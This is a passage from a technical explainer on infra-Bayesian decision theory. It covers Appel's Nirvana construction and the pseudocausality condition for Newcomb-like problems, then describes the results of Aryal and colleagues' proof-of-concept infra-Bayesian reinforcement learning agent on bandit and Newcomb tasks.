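With N = 100, the translation preserves both values. With N = 1, the traveller still pays, but the value of paying falls from 0.396 to 0.01. If the driver wrongly expects the traveller to refuse, the traveller has only a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the city and proving the driver wrong, and otherwise dies in the desert. The translation preserves the value of paying only if N is at least 39.6.

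Appel warned that in slightly different problems the translated agent makes the wrong decision. For example, suppose the traveller could set off on foot before the driver arrives, for an expected utility of 0.05. Waiting for the driver and paying is much better according to the belief function, but with N = 1 the translated agent walks.

If the driver's predictions are perfect, a larger N doesn't help distinguish paying from refusing. A traveller whom the driver expects to refuse has probability 0 of reaching the city, so Nirvana contributes 0 × N = 0 for every finite N, and paying and refusing both have a worst case of 0. The belief function still describes this problem, and gives 0.4 for paying and 0 for refusing.

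### When the agent can prove a prediction wrong

Appel's informal condition for a faithful translation is that an agent the predictor has misjudged must have a good chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. To state this formally, let h_π be the functional that the belief function gives for policy π, and let C be 1 on the histories that another policy π′ could produce and 0 elsewhere. The belief function is *pseudocausal* if

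h_π(CU + (1 − C)) ≥ h_π′(U)

for all π and π′ and every utility function U with values between 0 and 1. The left side is the value of playing π′ when the predictor expects π, with utility 1 wherever the agent's action contradicts the prediction. The right side is the value of playing π′ when the predictor expects it. So a mistaken prediction never leaves the agent worse off than a correct one.

This is the middle one of three forms of belief:

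- *Acausal* beliefs are the general case, in which the outcome may depend on the policy in any way.
- *Pseudocausal* beliefs can come from a single infradistribution over infinite histories. The agent's choice matters because it makes some of these histories inconsistent with what the agent does.
- *Causal* beliefs come from a single infradistribution over environments that respond to actions.

Appel proves that adding a Nirvana state turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one without changing the value of any policy. The inaccuracy in the hitchhiker problem comes from the earlier conversion of acausal beliefs to pseudocausal ones, which allows the predictor to be wrong.

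A weaker condition shows how valuable Nirvana has to be. Suppose the belief function gives each policy a credal set, and let P be any distribution in the set for π. We require that

P(histories that π′ could not produce) ≥ x × (distance from P to the set for π′),

where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this holds for all pairs of policies, the translation preserves values for every utility function that never exceeds x, with Nirvana worth 1. A prediction with a large effect must therefore leave the agent a large chance of proving it wrong. A prediction with a small effect may leave only a small chance.

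For the hitchhiker, let π be refusing and π′ paying. The probability on the left is 0.01, since the traveller can contradict the prediction only after reaching the city, and the distance is 0.99. So x is 1/99, and Nirvana is valuable enough if it is worth 99 times the highest ordinary utility. We can calculate this multiple for the best policy in other problems too. (The translation can only lower a policy's value, so the best policy stays best if its own value is preserved.)

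| Problem | Best policy | Chance of proving a mistaken prediction wrong | Sufficient value of Nirvana, as a multiple of the highest ordinary utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | 1 | 1 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | pay | 0.01 | 99 |
| Hitchhiker, perfect accuracy | pay | 0 | none |

In XOR blackmail, a blackmailer who can predict the agent's response sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has struck the agent's house, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Paying doesn't prevent the disaster. If the disaster has probability 0.1 and the blackmailer wrongly predicts that the agent would pay, the letter arrives with probability 0.9, and the agent can then refuse.

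These multiples are sufficient for every utility function, but a smaller multiple may be enough for a particular function. In the counterfactual mugging example, a Nirvana worth only 1 was enough because paying after tails had the lowest possible utility.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes fails the condition, as the hitchhiker problem does. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small box on seeing the large one full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds the large box empty, and what the agent would have done with the large box full is never observed.

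If Nirvana is infinitely valuable, any positive chance of proving the prediction wrong outweighs every ordinary result. Appel argues against this because a single hypothesis that offers some chance of infinite utility would dominate every other hypothesis in the agent's prior. With a finite value, the agent can weigh the chance of Nirvana against ordinary results, but it can represent fewer problems accurately.

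### Where Nirvana comes from

Some readers found the device artificial. One asked why we add impossible cases only to keep them from affecting the minimum, instead of just crossing them out. The same reader suspected that the solution merely returned what the modeller had put in.

Appel later argued that Nirvana follows from the way infradistributions are updated. Suppose the agent's beliefs are a set of distributions over infinite histories that include its own actions. To find out what happens under a policy, the agent updates this set on the event that the history is one the policy could produce. Appel chooses the value of histories outside the event differently than when updating on an observation. An agent that has chosen a policy no longer cares what would have happened under a different one, so the value should represent "this history is impossible".

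A contradiction leaves no a-measures to minimize over, and the infimum over an empty set is infinity. If payoffs can't exceed 1, the corresponding object is the pair (0, 1), which assigns every payoff the value 1. Updating with g = 1 is the same as replacing every excluded history with this pair. So if the agent's action contradicts a history, the contradiction counts as maximal utility, and the Nirvana state is just a name for this result.

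Appel's argument explains the value of Nirvana, but the modeller still has to decide which histories each prediction rules out and whether payoffs have an upper limit. The argument also depends on the agent judging policies by their worst case. If the agent judged them by their best case, we would have to give falsified predictions the minimum reward to get the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

Updating on its own policy in this way can lead an agent to take an action because it was confident that it wouldn't. If the agent's beliefs are a single distribution that gives an action probability 0.001, and it updates on that action with g = 1, it values the action at 0.999 or more, however bad the consequences are. Appel points out that this would be disastrous if the action were launching nuclear weapons.

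To avoid this, the set should contain, for each policy, a distribution under which the agent probably follows it. Suppose one distribution assigns probability 1 to the agent following a policy, with an average utility of 0.8, and another assigns it probability 0.3, with an average utility of 0.1. After the update, these are worth 0.8 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, so the policy is worth the lower value, 0.73. If we removed the first distribution and lowered the probability in the second to 0.01, the policy would be worth 0.991, and almost all of that would come from contradicting the agent's own forecast. With a suitable set, the agent also avoids the cosmic ray problem.

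This means the agent should not assign probabilities to its own choices, which seems strange for something that could examine its own program. One justification is that the agent chooses only after consulting its beliefs, so it can always do more computation than went into them. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Kosoy made the related point that an agent that thinks about itself can't have a perfect model of itself.

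*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* represents contradictions without an extra state. Its environments may give the possible observations a total probability below 1, and the paper interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, the environment where the predictor expects the agent to take one box would lose all its probability if the agent took both. For an agent that tries to minimise its worst-case expected loss, missing probability adds no loss, so it has the same effect as Nirvana.

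### An implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism. The agent stores only the corners of its infradistribution. It can combine hypotheses by averaging them with prior weights or by taking their union without weights, and it can nest these operations. At each step, it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite grid, including randomised ones. It then samples an action from the best policy and updates the corners.

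As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single a-measure and compared its results with those of a Bayesian agent that had the same hypotheses. They tested both agents on four bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. With the same random seeds, the two agents' results were identical.

In the next experiment, the probabilities could change at every step in an unknown way, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret, the shortfall from the best arm, is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1. The Bayesian agents in the experiment were certain of one pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with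 a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't determine.

For Newcomb's problem, they used the $1 and $10 payoffs above and a predictor of accuracy α. Taking one box is worth 10α on average, while taking both is worth

11 × (1 − α) + 1 × α = 11 − 10α,

so one box is better if α exceeds 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above this threshold and both below it, and earned the optimal reward.

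Aryal and colleagues contrast this with causal decision theory, under which the agent should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is. They also cite a result showing that reinforcement learners that estimate action values can converge only to *ratifiable* policies, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows the policy. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent that the predictor expects to take one box would earn $1 more by taking both.

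However, the agent had much less to do than those learners, because its model already contained all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the agent never updated the model. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can maximise a policy-dependent value, but doesn't test the update rule. An agent following evidential decision theory also takes one box when the predictor is accurate, though Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

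The last experiment does involve learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small probability of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents all assign prior probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms, but only the Bayesian agents assign one to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents either choose greedily or use Thompson sampling, which means sampling a hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

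| Actual probability of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
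| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the very large losses of a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but this protection increases its regret when the world is nearly always safe. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

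The Bayesian agents' priors were either correct or extremely wrong. The reported regrets are consistent with a 0.01 probability of losing 1,000 on each pull of the trapped arm, which makes the better arm in a risky world worse by 10 on average. At that probability, a greedy Bayesian agent that has identified which arm is better avoids that arm whenever it believes the probability of being in a risky world is above 0.04. A moderately cautious prior would probably have protected the Bayesian agent too.

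The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and no states that carry over from one step to the next. Aryal and colleagues also note that regret still grows linearly with time, and they leave decisions over several steps to future work. Counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker both require an agent to act on an observation while still accounting for the branch that didn't happen, so the experiments included neither problem.
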